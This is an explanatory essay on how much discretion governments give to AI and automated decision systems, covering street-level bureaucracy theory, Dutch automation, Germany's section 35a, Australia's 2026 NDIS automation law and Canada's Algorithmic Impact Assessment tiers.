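# How much discretion governments should give to AI systems

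## What it means to give a machine discretion

Much of the work of government consists of decisions about single cases, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, how much tax a household owes, whether a builder gets a permit, or which business an inspector visits. Officials used to make these decisions themselves, but software now supplies part of the judgement in many of them and all of it in some. A growing share of that software is artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly systems that derive their own criteria from past data. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) gives examples of European governments trying such systems to detect welfare and tax fraud, and in employment services, policing and child protection. In 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, reported that 67 per cent of its members used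 AI to improve public services and 30 per cent used it in making policy (cited in Goldsmith and Yang, 2026, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*).

Discretion is the latitude to use judgement where the rules do not fix the answer. Delegation means giving a person, body or machine authority to decide in one's name while remaining answerable. A minister who hands benefit claims to a caseworker delegates the decisions and also gives her discretion where the regulations do not fix the answer. A government gives a machine discretion when it lets the machine's output settle a matter that the regulations leave open.

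### Rules, standards and judgement

Goldsmith and Yang start from a broad definition that the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis offered in 1969. Under it, an officer has discretion when the limits on his power leave him free to choose among courses of action or inaction. So a police officer who lets a speeding driver go with a warning uses discretion just as much as one who writes a ticket.

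A rule fixes the answer in advance. "The limit is 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and anyone with a speedometer can apply it. A standard names a value or an aim and leaves someone to judge how it applies. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and a court applying it has to weigh the rain, the traffic and the children on the pavement. Many laws mix the two. A student grant may depend on parental income, which is a number, and on whether the parents are "unwilling to pay", which takes judgement. Even a plain rule needs some interpretation, since someone has to decide, for example, what counts as income.

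In *Dimensions of Discretion*, Hupe (2013) distinguishes four views of discretion from different academic disciplines. Lawyers look for authority that a rule grants within stated limits, and economists for the room an agent has when the person he works for cannot watch everything he does. Sociologists study the judgement people use on the job, whether or not anyone formally gave it to them, while the political view concerns the use of public power for public ends. The difference between the legal and sociological views matters most for software, because a system may have no formal discretion and still settle, in practice, questions that the law left open.

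### The officials at the front line

The standard account of discretion in public services comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. His *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969) defined a "street-level bureaucrat" as a public employee who deals constantly with citizens, works with considerable independence, and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. His main cases were police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. They have too little time and information, often work under threat, and face contradictory expectations, so they develop shortcuts. A policeman who has no time to find out who started a bar fight may arrest both men. A judge with tens of thousands of cases a year sets bail without knowing the defendant's background.

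Lipsky made the idea famous in his 1980 book, where he concluded that public policy is in important ways made in the "crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers", because that is where general rules are applied to particular people. He thought no reform could entirely remove these workers' discretion in social welfare programmes.

There are two reasons to give officials discretion, and better machines affect them differently. The first is that nobody can write instructions that cover every case, so someone has to interpret them and fill gaps. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, trace this reason to Lipsky and the organisation theorist Herbert Simon. It weakens as software gets better at handling varied cases. The second comes from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argued that officials differ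 in their moral outlook and that these differences correct one another across an agency. Better information processing does not provide this correction, and Schmitz and Bryson expect it to do harm if one uniform system takes over judgements that many different people used to make.

Human discretion has drawbacks too, and prejudice is not the only one. Pokharel and Das (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can override the recommended allocation only a limited number of times in a period. Her best policy is to override when the expected gain to the client exceeds a threshold that changes with the time and number of overrides remaining. In records from a homelessness service, they found that overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. This suggests that an official's willingness to make an exception depends on the calendar as well as the client's need, though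 the finding is descriptive and does not prove that people who arrived at other times fared worse.

### How discretion moved to the people who write the software

Computers did not simply remove this latitude. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows two Dutch agencies through several decades of automation. The clearer case is student grants. Grant officers originally knew their students, telephoned them, and decided who was gifted and poor enough for a grant. Girls received less because they could sew their own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

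The department installed its first computers in the mid-1960s to store data and print letters. Automating one step forced the agency to standardise the step before it, which left officers less and less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 spelled out the assessment in detail. From then on clerks typed in forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. Later the students entered the data themselves. Bovens and Zouridis call the three stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

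A Dutch police officer used to stop a speeding driver, form an impression, and choose between a warning and a ticket, and a prosecutor and a judge might review the case. After 1990, cameras recorded the number plate and a central office sent a fixed fine without anyone considering the circumstances. This made treatment more equal, because the driver's manners no longer affected the outcome. But the new law also stopped prosecutors from reducing a fine when the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing.

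The judgement that front-line officials used to exercise passed to the system's designers. They had to turn the statute into decision trees, choose definitions where the law was vague, and link one agency's data to another's. These are choices about what the law means. The student grant software applied one reading of the travel-expenses scheme, which the administrative court rejected. Until a court rejects it, a designer's interpretation applies to every student, whereas a grant officer's applied only to the students on his list.

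In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report that computers decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. Data analysts had joined programmers in exercising discretion, choosing which patterns mark a taxpayer as a risk and which returns pass through a "green lane". Ministers and senior managers kept formal authority because they still had to approve each new computer application, but the authors doubted that political control over the technical staff was strong.

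Bovens and Zouridis's account covers large offices that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and its evidence comes from one country. They did not extend it to teaching, nursing or policing. Other researchers doubt that frontline staff lost as much discretion as they describe. In a 2007 study of Dutch subsidy decisions, Jorna and Wagenaar found that caseworkers still had room for interpretation that the computer records did not show. Goldsmith and Yang conclude that AI redistributes discretion among managers, frontline staff, machines and citizens, with officials having less in routine work and sometimes more in complex cases where better data help them judge.

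### When the machine itself has latitude

The Dutch grant and fine systems follow programmed instructions, so the same data produce the same result, and in principle a person could find the instruction behind it. In practice, Zouridis and colleagues found that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules in the tax and child benefit systems, because staff had been adding to the programs for years. With machine learning, developers choose the data and the outcome to predict, and training produces the weights that turn a person's circumstances into a score. Mitrou and colleagues point out that such a system builds its own criteria from historical records and may change them as more data arrive. No designer has decided how the system should treat a lone parent with irregular earnings. In the sociologist's sense, some of the discretion now lies with the system, though no statute put it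 there.

A system can therefore have either discretion or authority without the other. A speed camera system issues fines without an official, but the law leaves it no room for judgment. A learned risk model takes into account circumstances that no rule mentions, yet its score may do no more than move a file to the top of an official's pile.

Scholars disagree on whether "delegation" is the right word for giving AI systems discretion. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies principal-agent theory, which economists use to describe one party acting for another. Policymakers are the principals, and a system that reviews tax returns or flags welfare fraud is an agent whose behaviour in new situations they cannot fully foresee. Schmitz and Bryson resist treating the system as an agent, because agencies keep officials in line through promotion, dismissal and the law, which work only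 on beings that care about them. They would class an AI system as part of the agency's structure, like its forms and procedures, and make a person responsible for everything it does. On either account, saying "the computer decided" does not meet a government's duty to answer for the decision.

### Five levels of machine authority

Authority comes in degrees. On the scale below, a machine "decides" when its output takes effect as the agency's decision.

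1. The system supplies information. It measures, retrieves or summarises, and an official decides.
2. The system recommends. It produces a score, a ranking or a proposed outcome, and an official decides.
3. The system decides subject to approval. It produces a complete decision, which has no effect until an official accepts it.
4. The system decides subject to veto. The decision takes effect unless an official steps in.
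5. The system decides unreviewed. No official looks at the case unless the person affected objects.

A "human in the loop" requirement means that a person must approve or decide each case before the outcome takes effect. The first three levels all satisfy it, and approval is its weakest form. The fourth level is called "human on the loop" because a person watches the system as it acts and can intervene, but does not approve each case. The fifth level has neither kind of oversight. "Decision support" usually refers to the first two levels, and "automated decision" to any outcome that takes effect without a person judging the individual case.

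Approval and veto differ in what happens when the official does nothing. If the system needs approval, an unread case stays undecided, but if the official can only veto, the system's decision goes through. An understaffed agency will therefore build up a backlog under approval and let decisions through unchecked under a veto. Either can harm a claimant waiting for money. Approval can also become a formality, as it had for the Dutch grant officers pressing their button, and how often reviewers catch a machine's errors is an empirical question.

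*When is a decision automated* notes that public systems mostly inform or assist an official, and that governments tend to answer complaints about a system by pointing out that it does not make the final decision, as happened with a British visa algorithm. The paper adds that a system can violate fundamental rights without being fully automated, and gives as an example the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, over which the government resigned in 2021.

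One administrative process may also contain several decisions at different levels. In the Dutch tax system, a computer uses fraud-risk rules to choose which returns to set aside for a tax official. The official's handling of those returns looks like human judgement, but no official reviews the returns the computer lets through.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes another scale, with five levels of "allowed autonomy" for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with several steps). The levels run from agents that act only when a person calls on them to agents with delegated authority within set policies. A system's level reflects how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume, not what the system can do, and this distinction also applies to government. A system as crude as a speed camera can therefore be at the top of the scale with a very capable one at the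 bottom.

### Three criteria for choosing a level

Three features of a system might bear on how high it should go.

Modelling people means inferring or predicting what a person is like or will do, as opposed to measuring a thing or applying a rule to stated facts. Jacob Kaplan-Moss worked in 2021 for an investment studio building public-sector start-ups. Of the proposals he saw there, he counted predicting the behaviour of wildfires among the clear public goods, and claims to predict crime among the ideas he found fraudulent or frightening. That is one practitioner's opinion, but there are reasons for it. People, unlike fires, may change their behaviour because of a forecast. A prediction about a person also rests on the records of other people who resemble her, and although she can correct a wrong fact in her file, she has no obvious way to refute a probability. But officials also model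 people constantly. The Dutch traffic officer, for example, wrote a ticket when the driver seemed the type to shrug off a warning. The criterion singles out a kind of judgement that is also troublesome when humans make it.

Human impact is how severe, widespread and hard to reverse the harm to people would be if the system erred. The argument for using it as a criterion is that checking takes time and money, which an agency should spend where mistakes do the most damage. Spread matters more with software than with staff, because a faulty program repeats its fault in every case. Software can also make mistakes harder to reverse. Zouridis and colleagues found that in the Dutch systems, once an agency had recorded a decision as a code and passed it on, staff could not delete the code after withdrawing the decision, only attach a note. The difficulty with the criterion is that high stakes are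 also a reason to want the more accurate decider, which may be the machine.

A system meets the public interest criterion if its main users are agents of the state exercising public power, rather than members of the public using it for themselves. Despite its name, the criterion does not measure whether the system does good. *Promises and Pitfalls of Algorithm Use by State Authorities* gives the main reason it matters, which is that citizens do not use a state system themselves but are subject to its results and often cannot opt out. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that the state holds a monopoly on violence. There may also be a constitutional obstacle. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) raises doubts about handing core functions of government to autonomous systems without meaningful oversight, because Australia's constitution assumes delegation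 to human actors. A weakness of the criterion is that nearly everything a government runs will meet it. It separates an agency's fraud detector from a benefits calculator that citizens use at home, but it cannot rank two systems that both belong to the tax office.

No published law or framework appears to use the three criteria together under these names, so the combination is best treated as an analytical scheme. Each is common on its own. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has scaled its requirements to assessed risk since 2019, and ACUS (2024), a US federal body that advises on administrative procedure, offers it as a model. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) calls for a human in or on the loop where a highly automated system could harm people's integrity or rights. The closest match to the full scheme is the "Non-Delegable Core" in *Governing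 Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), which withholds from algorithms, however capable, any decision that determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences or needs contextual moral judgement. Irreversibility falls under human impact, and coercive power is close to the public interest criterion, but the core does not consider whether the system models people. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) instead sorts decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

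### Four systems

Four examples show how the criteria apply to software. A flood forecasting system predicts river levels from rainfall and gauge readings. An arithmetic check recalculates the sums on a tax return from the taxpayer's figures. A fraud-risk score estimates how likely a benefit claim is to be fraudulent. An automatic budget turns the answers from a disability assessment into an amount of money or hours of care.

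| System | Does it model people? | How great is the harm if it errs? | Are its main users agents of the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood forecasting | No | High | In part |
| Arithmetic check on tax returns | No | Low | Yes |
| Fraud-risk score for benefit claims | Yes | Moderate to high | Yes |
| Automatic budget for disability support | Yes | High | Yes |

Some of these answers depend on details. The answer for the flood forecast is "in part" because emergency services use it to close roads and order evacuations, while residents use it to decide whether to move the car. The tax check rates "low" because a wrong sum usually involves only money, which the office can refund. In the Netherlands, though, the tax decision also fixes a citizen's official income, which other agencies use for means-tested schemes, so an error there can affect much more than the tax bill.

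The harm from the fraud score depends on what happens after it flags someone. In the Dutch System Risk Indication network, a national agency linked files from several public bodies, a ministry assessed the hits, and the body that had asked for the analysis could then open an enquiry. A person wrongly flagged might face some unwelcome questions. If an agency instead stops payments because of the score, the same error can leave that person unable to pay the rent.

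The disability budget is the least obvious "yes" on modelling people, because the program does not predict misconduct. It does infer how much help a person needs from a limited set of answers, which is a judgement about what the person is like. If the legislature had fixed a sum for each listed condition, the program would only be applying a rule and the answer would be "no". The harm from an error is high either way. Someone who loses hours of help with washing, eating or getting out of bed is harmed from the first day, and a later back payment does not replace the care they missed.

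## The view that discretion belongs to people and only fixed rules should be automated

Many administrative lawyers would let a computer pay out a disability benefit if the statute fixes the sum, but would have a person judge what the claimant needs if the statute provides for "reasonable and necessary" support.

### The argument in steps

1. Legislatures leave officials room for judgement because no rule can foresee every case.
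2. An official uses that room lawfully only by attending to the person concerned. Someone who decides every case alike has not used the discretion at all.
3. A computer system applies one pattern to everyone, whether a programmer wrote the pattern or training produced it. It cannot respond to a circumstance that the pattern leaves out.
4. A system may therefore apply fixed rules, where the legislature wanted the same answer for everyone in the same position, and no more.

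The American law professor Danielle Citron gave an early version of this view in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She argued that agencies should automate rules, which computers apply consistently and without personal prejudice, and leave standards to people, who can weigh facts that nobody listed beforehand. She also warned that programmers tend to turn standards into rules because code needs definite instructions.

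Mitrou and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe to describe the legal duty to consider the individual. An authority that applies uniform criteria to every case without considering the specific situation may be misusing its discretionary power, which may make its decision unlawful.

Reuben Binns's *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) is the main source of the claim that systems cannot attend to individuals. It discusses "individual justice", the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits and not by generalising from others. Suppose a woman applies for emergency housing. A learned model compares her with past applicants of similar age, income and number of children. Adding more variables makes the comparison group smaller, but the model still assesses her as a member of a group. If she is homeless because the sister who had promised her a room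 has died, an official can see that this matters even though no form asks about it.

One reply is that officials generalise too. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that even judgements we call individual rest on generalisations from earlier cases, and Lipsky's judge, who set bail for thousands of strangers, was hardly treating each one as an individual. A defender of the view can answer that officials are at least able to drop a generalisation when someone tells them something unexpected, but in a busy office they may seldom do so.

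Mitrou and colleagues themselves stop short of a ban. They name four features of complex government decisions that call for more human control:

- there are many pieces of information to consider, and some are unstructured (a letter, say, as opposed to a number in a field) or unknown in advance;
- the system learned its rules from historical records that lack some of this information;
- it is unclear which law applies;
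- the decision-maker has to balance competing values, rights or interests.

In such cases they would use AI only to make recommendations, or at least keep a person in the loop. They do not say whether one feature is enough. Requiring all four would cover very few decisions, while requiring only one would cover nearly every contested decision.

The list also mixes limits of technology with problems that better technology may not solve. Unstructured information was a serious obstacle when the paper appeared in 2021, but a language model can now read the housing applicant's letter and take account of her sister's death. A case for human discretion that rests on what machines cannot do will weaken as models improve. But balancing competing rights may have no correct answer for a better model to find.

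### The non-delegable core

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* argues for a "non-delegable core" on the grounds that someone must answer for a decision, however good the machine is. The paper concedes that nobody has settled whether human judgement is superior. An agency can log a system's outputs, inspect its logic and audit its results, but accountability also requires a person or institution that others can punish, remove or overrule, and whose authority traces back through an unbroken chain to the people subject to it. A program cannot fill that role, and neither can an official who formally reviews its output without the capacity or authority to contest it.

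The core and the rule against automating discretion overlap only in part. An order to deport someone belongs in the core even if the statute leaves no discretion, because the state is using force and determining a basic right. Choosing which of two community groups gets a hall on Tuesday evenings involves discretion but probably falls outside the core.

The paper's argument also needs another premise to show that a person must decide every case. Parliament can dismiss a minister over a system that decides a million cases, so someone who can be removed is already accountable for each decision. The missing premise might be that nobody can really bear responsibility for decisions they never saw, which is plausible for a deportation but much less so for a parking permit.

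### Germany's section 35a

Germany's general law on administrative procedure bars fully automating discretionary decisions. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act (a binding decision in a single case) entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment".

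German lawyers distinguish two kinds of latitude. Discretion concerns what an authority does once the statutory conditions are met. For example, a building authority that finds an illegal extension usually may order its demolition but does not have to. A margin of assessment concerns whether a vague condition is met, in the few fields where courts leave that judgement largely to the authority, such as the marking of state examinations. A vague term alone does not create a margin of assessment. If a court would decide for itself what the term means, section 35a does not rule out automation.

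Many decisions are discretionary only in part. Before the building authority considers demolition, it has to establish whether the extension had a permit, which is a matter of record. Because the section covers only acts issued *entirely* by machine, the authority may let software check the permit and measure the extension against the plans if an official then decides whether to order demolition. It may not automate the whole decision just because most of it is mechanical. Commentators disagree about whether a decision may be fully automated when the law grants discretion but the facts leave only one lawful outcome.

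The official must also exercise judgment rather than just press a button to accept the computer's proposal, because German courts can annul a discretionary decision if the authority failed to use its discretion. However, a court will check this only if someone sues.

The ban does not cover taxes and social benefits, the areas with the most cases, because they come under separate codes. Those codes' sections on automation do not mention discretion, and allow automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case.

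### Australia's "evaluative determinations"

In August 2026 Australia took the opposite approach in a law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The bill, dated 14 May (Parliament of Australia, 2026, *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26*), mainly aimed to slow the scheme's growth and fight fraud, but one part gave the agency that runs the scheme express authority to automate decisions. The Senate passed the bill on 18 August by 28 votes to 12, with 36 senators not voting (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore*). The lower house agreed the next day, and the governor-general signed it on 20 August, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026). The automation provisions took effect a week later.

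The law allows computer programs to make an "evaluative determination", which means "a discretion being exercised", "an evaluative judgement being made" or "a state of mind being formed". This wording comes from Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government's commentary on the bill as it went to the Senate. None of the Senate amendments listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concerns automation, so the definition should be unchanged in the Act.

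The phrase "a state of mind being formed" covers even some routine checks. The agency may pay a claim only if its chief executive is satisfied that the right person made it, on the right form and in time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so comparing a date with a deadline counts as an evaluative determination. In Germany the same check would involve neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Defenders of human discretion would gladly let a computer do some of the work that the Australian law calls evaluative.

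Before automating such a determination, the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure". It lists circumstances, which must be objective enough for a program to detect, and the outcome that must always follow from each. Any case that fits none of them goes to an official. In the memorandum's example, the program approves a claim for assistive equipment if the equipment costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the claimant's plan. Otherwise, an official decides.

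The Act itself allows automation under only a few sections, chiefly those on claims, payments and the grouping of supports in a plan. The minister can add any other provision by an instrument that Parliament may disallow. If the provision involves evaluative determinations, the minister must first be satisfied that adding it is appropriate.

The government's case rests largely on the agency's workload of more than 660,000 claims a day, which no staff could process by hand. Computers already do much of this work, and the government wanted clear legal authority for them. It also argues that the procedure leaves real judgement to people, and that the chief executive, who may not delegate these powers, is legally responsible for whatever the programs do. The government left out the sections on new-style support plans because nobody had yet settled how automation would work there.

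Brennan, Sacher and Santow's submission to the Australian Senate, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (2026), gives the fullest statement of the objections. All three work at the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, and Edward Santow is a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner. They illustrate the distinction between fixed rules and discretion with an imaginary benefit. If the law grants it to every citizen on a certain database, a computer can check the list at least as accurately as a clerk. If the law instead grants it to citizens who would be at risk of poverty without it, someone has to judge how likely each applicant is to become poor.

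The three knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised computers to make the second kind of judgement. They thought the minister's power to add provisions could in theory lead to the whole scheme being automated. They also objected that Parliament cannot disallow a standard operating procedure, and that the bill did not require ordinary staff to oversee decisions. They proposed a general bar on automating discretion, evaluative judgement and the forming of a state of mind, except where automation clearly benefits the person affected.

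The submission's bar copies the bill's three categories, so it is just as broad. Taken literally, it would stop a computer from rejecting a claim for arriving late. But the submission has a good answer to the complaint that the bar would halt the payment system, since a program could still approve claims under the exception.

### What happens to the right of review

The law treats a computer's decision as the chief executive's own, so people can seek internal review of an automated decision, go to the Administrative Review Tribunal or sue wherever they could have done so over a human decision. Weisenberger wrote that the law removes the right of appeal. Santow and Sacher, in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (2026), wrote that the bill replaces regular internal review by a more senior officer with intervention whenever the chief executive chooses. The Parliament of Australia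 memorandum supports neither description.

Officials normally cannot review decisions they took part in, which would have disqualified the chief executive from reviewing any automated decision. Section 59B(6) lifts this restriction, so the person legally responsible for the decision may also review it.

The law also adds a power to replace a computer's decision that is not "correct or preferable", with effect from the date of the original decision. Only the chief executive can use this power, so staff who notice a mistake cannot use it to correct the decision. Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck, and point out that a participant cannot make the chief executive consider a request.

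Proposed rules on support plans could matter more to participants than any of this. An assessor would interview the person, and a tool called I-CAN would turn the answers into a budget that staff could not amend. The assessment would count as an input to the plan and could not itself be reviewed. According to *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), even the tribunal could only order the agency to reassess the person with the same tool. Participants could still appeal, but no person at any stage could set a different budget.

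### Kate Chaney's bill

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on automated decisions across the federal government on 7 September 2026, less than three weeks after the NDIS law was signed. According to her summary, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, to have high-risk decisions overseen by people who can override them, and to offer a fast review.

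Brennan and colleagues proposed a general bar on automating discretion. None of Chaney's published summaries contains one, and her policy paper sorts decisions by risk instead. She counts a decision as high-risk if it significantly affects a person's rights, as cancelling a benefit does, if it is very complex, or if it has little human oversight. She also accepts that some uses may be too dangerous to allow at all. Under her scheme, a computer could make a discretionary decision with small consequences, but a simple decision with grave consequences would need a person able to overrule it, even if the law left nothing to judgement.

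The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill would carry out two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. Private member's bills like this one rarely become law in Australia without the government's support. The government has separately asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for all federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

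### Discretion inside fixed rules

The view that machines should only apply rules assumes that applying a rule involves no discretion. But somebody used discretion to write the rule, as the designers of the Dutch student grant program did. Citron's main example was a Colorado benefits system that applied hundreds of rules in which programmers had misstated the law.

The Australian procedure formally turns judgement into rules. Deciding whether a piece of equipment is reasonable and necessary for someone takes judgement, but once the chief executive has set a cost limit and a list of approved items, a program can make the decision. Whoever chose a limit of, say, 1,500 dollars rather than 500 still exercised discretion, but did so once, for everybody, before anyone had applied. The law therefore follows the maxim that computers should apply only fixed rules, yet its critics regard it as the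 most radical departure from that maxim in Australian legislation. Section 35a has the same weakness, because the German bar disappears if the legislature changes "may" to "must" in a statute, even though the people affected differ from one another as much as before.

Defenders might reply that it matters who writes the rule. Citron wanted agencies to open the rules in their software to the same public scrutiny as new regulations, and Brennan and colleagues want Parliament itself to specify which objective parts of a discretionary decision a computer may handle. The government went part of the way. An amendment described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) requires the chief executive to publish certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, which gives people time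 to read a procedure but hardly enough to organise against it.

Another reply is that a fixed rule does little harm to discretion if it leaves room for exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a British ministry had refused investment grants for any item costing less than 25 pounds, so a company that had spent more than four million pounds on gas cylinders, at about 20 pounds each, got no grant for them. The House of Lords accepted the limit, even though the grants were discretionary, because the ministry had remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

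The Australian procedure does only moderately well on this test. It sends a case to a person when the facts match none of the listed circumstances. If they do match, the listed outcome always follows, so someone with an unusual reason whose case meets a listed ground for refusal will be refused, and has to seek a review or hope the chief executive notices the case. German law handles this better because it requires an authority that uses automatic systems to take account of facts about the individual case that the automatic process would miss.

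Both sides in Australia could probably accept an arrangement in which computers approve applications and people handle refusals. The memorandum's equipment example works this way, and Santow and Sacher wrote that they would be less concerned if the bill covered only simple cases of that kind. An applicant who exceeds an arbitrary cost limit then only has to wait for an official. But the public pays for wrong approvals, and a faulty rule would repeat them in every similar case, which is a serious drawback in a scheme where officials are trying to reduce fraud.

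The government also wants computers to refuse some claims, for example when a payment would exceed the budget in a participant's plan. A fixed rule can check whether a payment fits the budget, but the statute lets the agency pay more when the participant has been a victim of fraud, and the memorandum expects a person to decide those cases. Unless someone has already recorded the fraud, the program will refuse the claim, and the participant will have to know about the exception to ask for it.

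## The view that machine authority should shrink as the possible harm grows

A program that refuses any payment above a claimant's budget applies the same rule to a box of gloves and a wheelchair repair. Wrongly refusing the gloves costs a claimant a little money, but wrongly refusing the repair may keep someone indoors for a month. Most current rules on government software are based on the view that a machine should have less authority when its mistakes could do more harm. Kate Chaney's bill, which sorts decisions by risk, reflects this view. It gives discretion less weight than German lawyers or the Australian critics do.

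The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in its checklist on human intervention that oversight should be proportionate to the risk to individuals and society. Processing that puts people's rights at high risk therefore needs more formal and robust oversight, while lighter arrangements may be enough for other processing.

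The main argument is that staff have little time to check decisions. An agency that makes 200,000 decisions a year but can read only 5,000 files properly prevents more harm by reading those with the most at stake than by choosing 5,000 at random.

To act on this argument, an agency can either take the decision away from the machine as the stakes rise, or let the machine keep deciding and add tests, notices and appeals. Only the first approach reduces the machine's authority. Canada takes that approach above a certain score, while the European Union and the United States mostly add safeguards.

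### Why severity times probability is not enough

Engineers often calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. This works for parking fines. If a city's cameras issue 200,000 notices a year and 1 per cent are wrong, 2,000 drivers are wrongly fined. At $50 each, the errors cost $100,000. The city can refund the money, which leaves the drivers roughly where they were.

Now suppose a child protection agency relies on a risk score and wrongly removes ten children from their parents in a year. To calculate the total harm, we have to put a price on each removal. At $10,000 the total is $100,000, so the two systems are equally harmful. At $1 million, the removals are a hundred times worse. The result depends almost entirely on a price that no one can observe, because a child's time with her parents is not bought or sold, and court damages do not restore it.

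A total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. The parking errors cost 2,000 people $50 each, while ten families bear all of the other sum. The error rates are also not equally easy to estimate. The city can check a sample of photographs, but the agency cannot see what would have happened to a child who had stayed at home, so it could hardly know even the figure of ten.

Defenders of multiplication can fairly reply that an agency puts an implicit price on harms whenever it reviews some decisions and not others, even if it refuses to name one. Transport departments put a value on a statistical life when they choose which junction to rebuild. But an agency deciding what to review rarely needs an exact price. If one tool leads to ten wrongful removals and another to six, and both protect the same number of children, the second is better whatever price is put on a removal. To decide where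 reviewers should spend their time, the agency only has to rank removals above parking notices. This helps to explain why governments sort systems into levels or categories instead of calculating a cost for each.

A refund corrects a mistaken fine only if the driver asks for it. If three-quarters of the 2,000 drivers pay without complaint, the city keeps $75,000 that nobody owed, and a driver who cannot pay may face penalties much larger than the fine. In child protection, wrongly removing a child and leaving a child in a violent home can both cause severe harm, so high severity does not settle whether the caseworker or the score should decide.

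### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's federal government has the most explicit scheme. Department staff must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of an automated decision system's design phase and again before the system goes live. They must also publish the final results.

According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the version of May 2026 has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions fall into six areas. The calculation then runs as follows:

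1. Add the points from the six risk areas to get the raw impact score.
2. Add the points for mitigation, such as consulting stakeholders, testing data for bias and keeping an audit trail.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of the maximum (in practice 62 points out of 77), deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise leave the raw score as it is.
4. Divide the result by 169. The percentage gives one of four impact levels.

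This example uses an invented system that approves or refuses applications for an emergency heating grant. The maximums below are official, and the system's scores are made up.

| Risk area | Maximum points | Heating grant system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 34 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 98 |

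If the department scores 50 for mitigation, it gets no deduction. Its 98 points are 58 per cent of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III.

The level determines what the department must do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set out these requirements in its 2023 version:

| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical impact | Who may make the final decision | Approval to operate |
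|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | Deputy head (the department's top official) |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person | Treasury Board (a cabinet committee) |

On the five-step scale of machine authority, a system at Level I or II may reach the top step, where it makes decisions without review. A system at Level III or IV may go no higher than the third step, where a decision has no effect until an official accepts it. The other duties increase more gradually. Level I requires no outside review, Levels II and III require at least one expert reviewer, and Level IV requires two.

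The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the line between Levels II and III. The draft proposed that people should be able to override a system at the lower levels too, and that a senior official should approve even a Level I system. The government's summary of the final amendment, in *Progress on AI in government*, mentions stronger transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, but does not mention any change to who makes the final decision.

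### What the Canadian score measures

The deduction can remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision on a heating grant. Suppose the department consults more widely, documents its data checks and raises its mitigation score from 50 to 62. The raw score of 98 falls to 83.3, or 49 per cent, and the system drops to Level II, where that requirement does not apply. Better data checks may well make wrong refusals rarer, but each wrong refusal still leaves a family just as cold. The deduction lets a lower probability of error offset severity, which the child removal example makes hard to justify.

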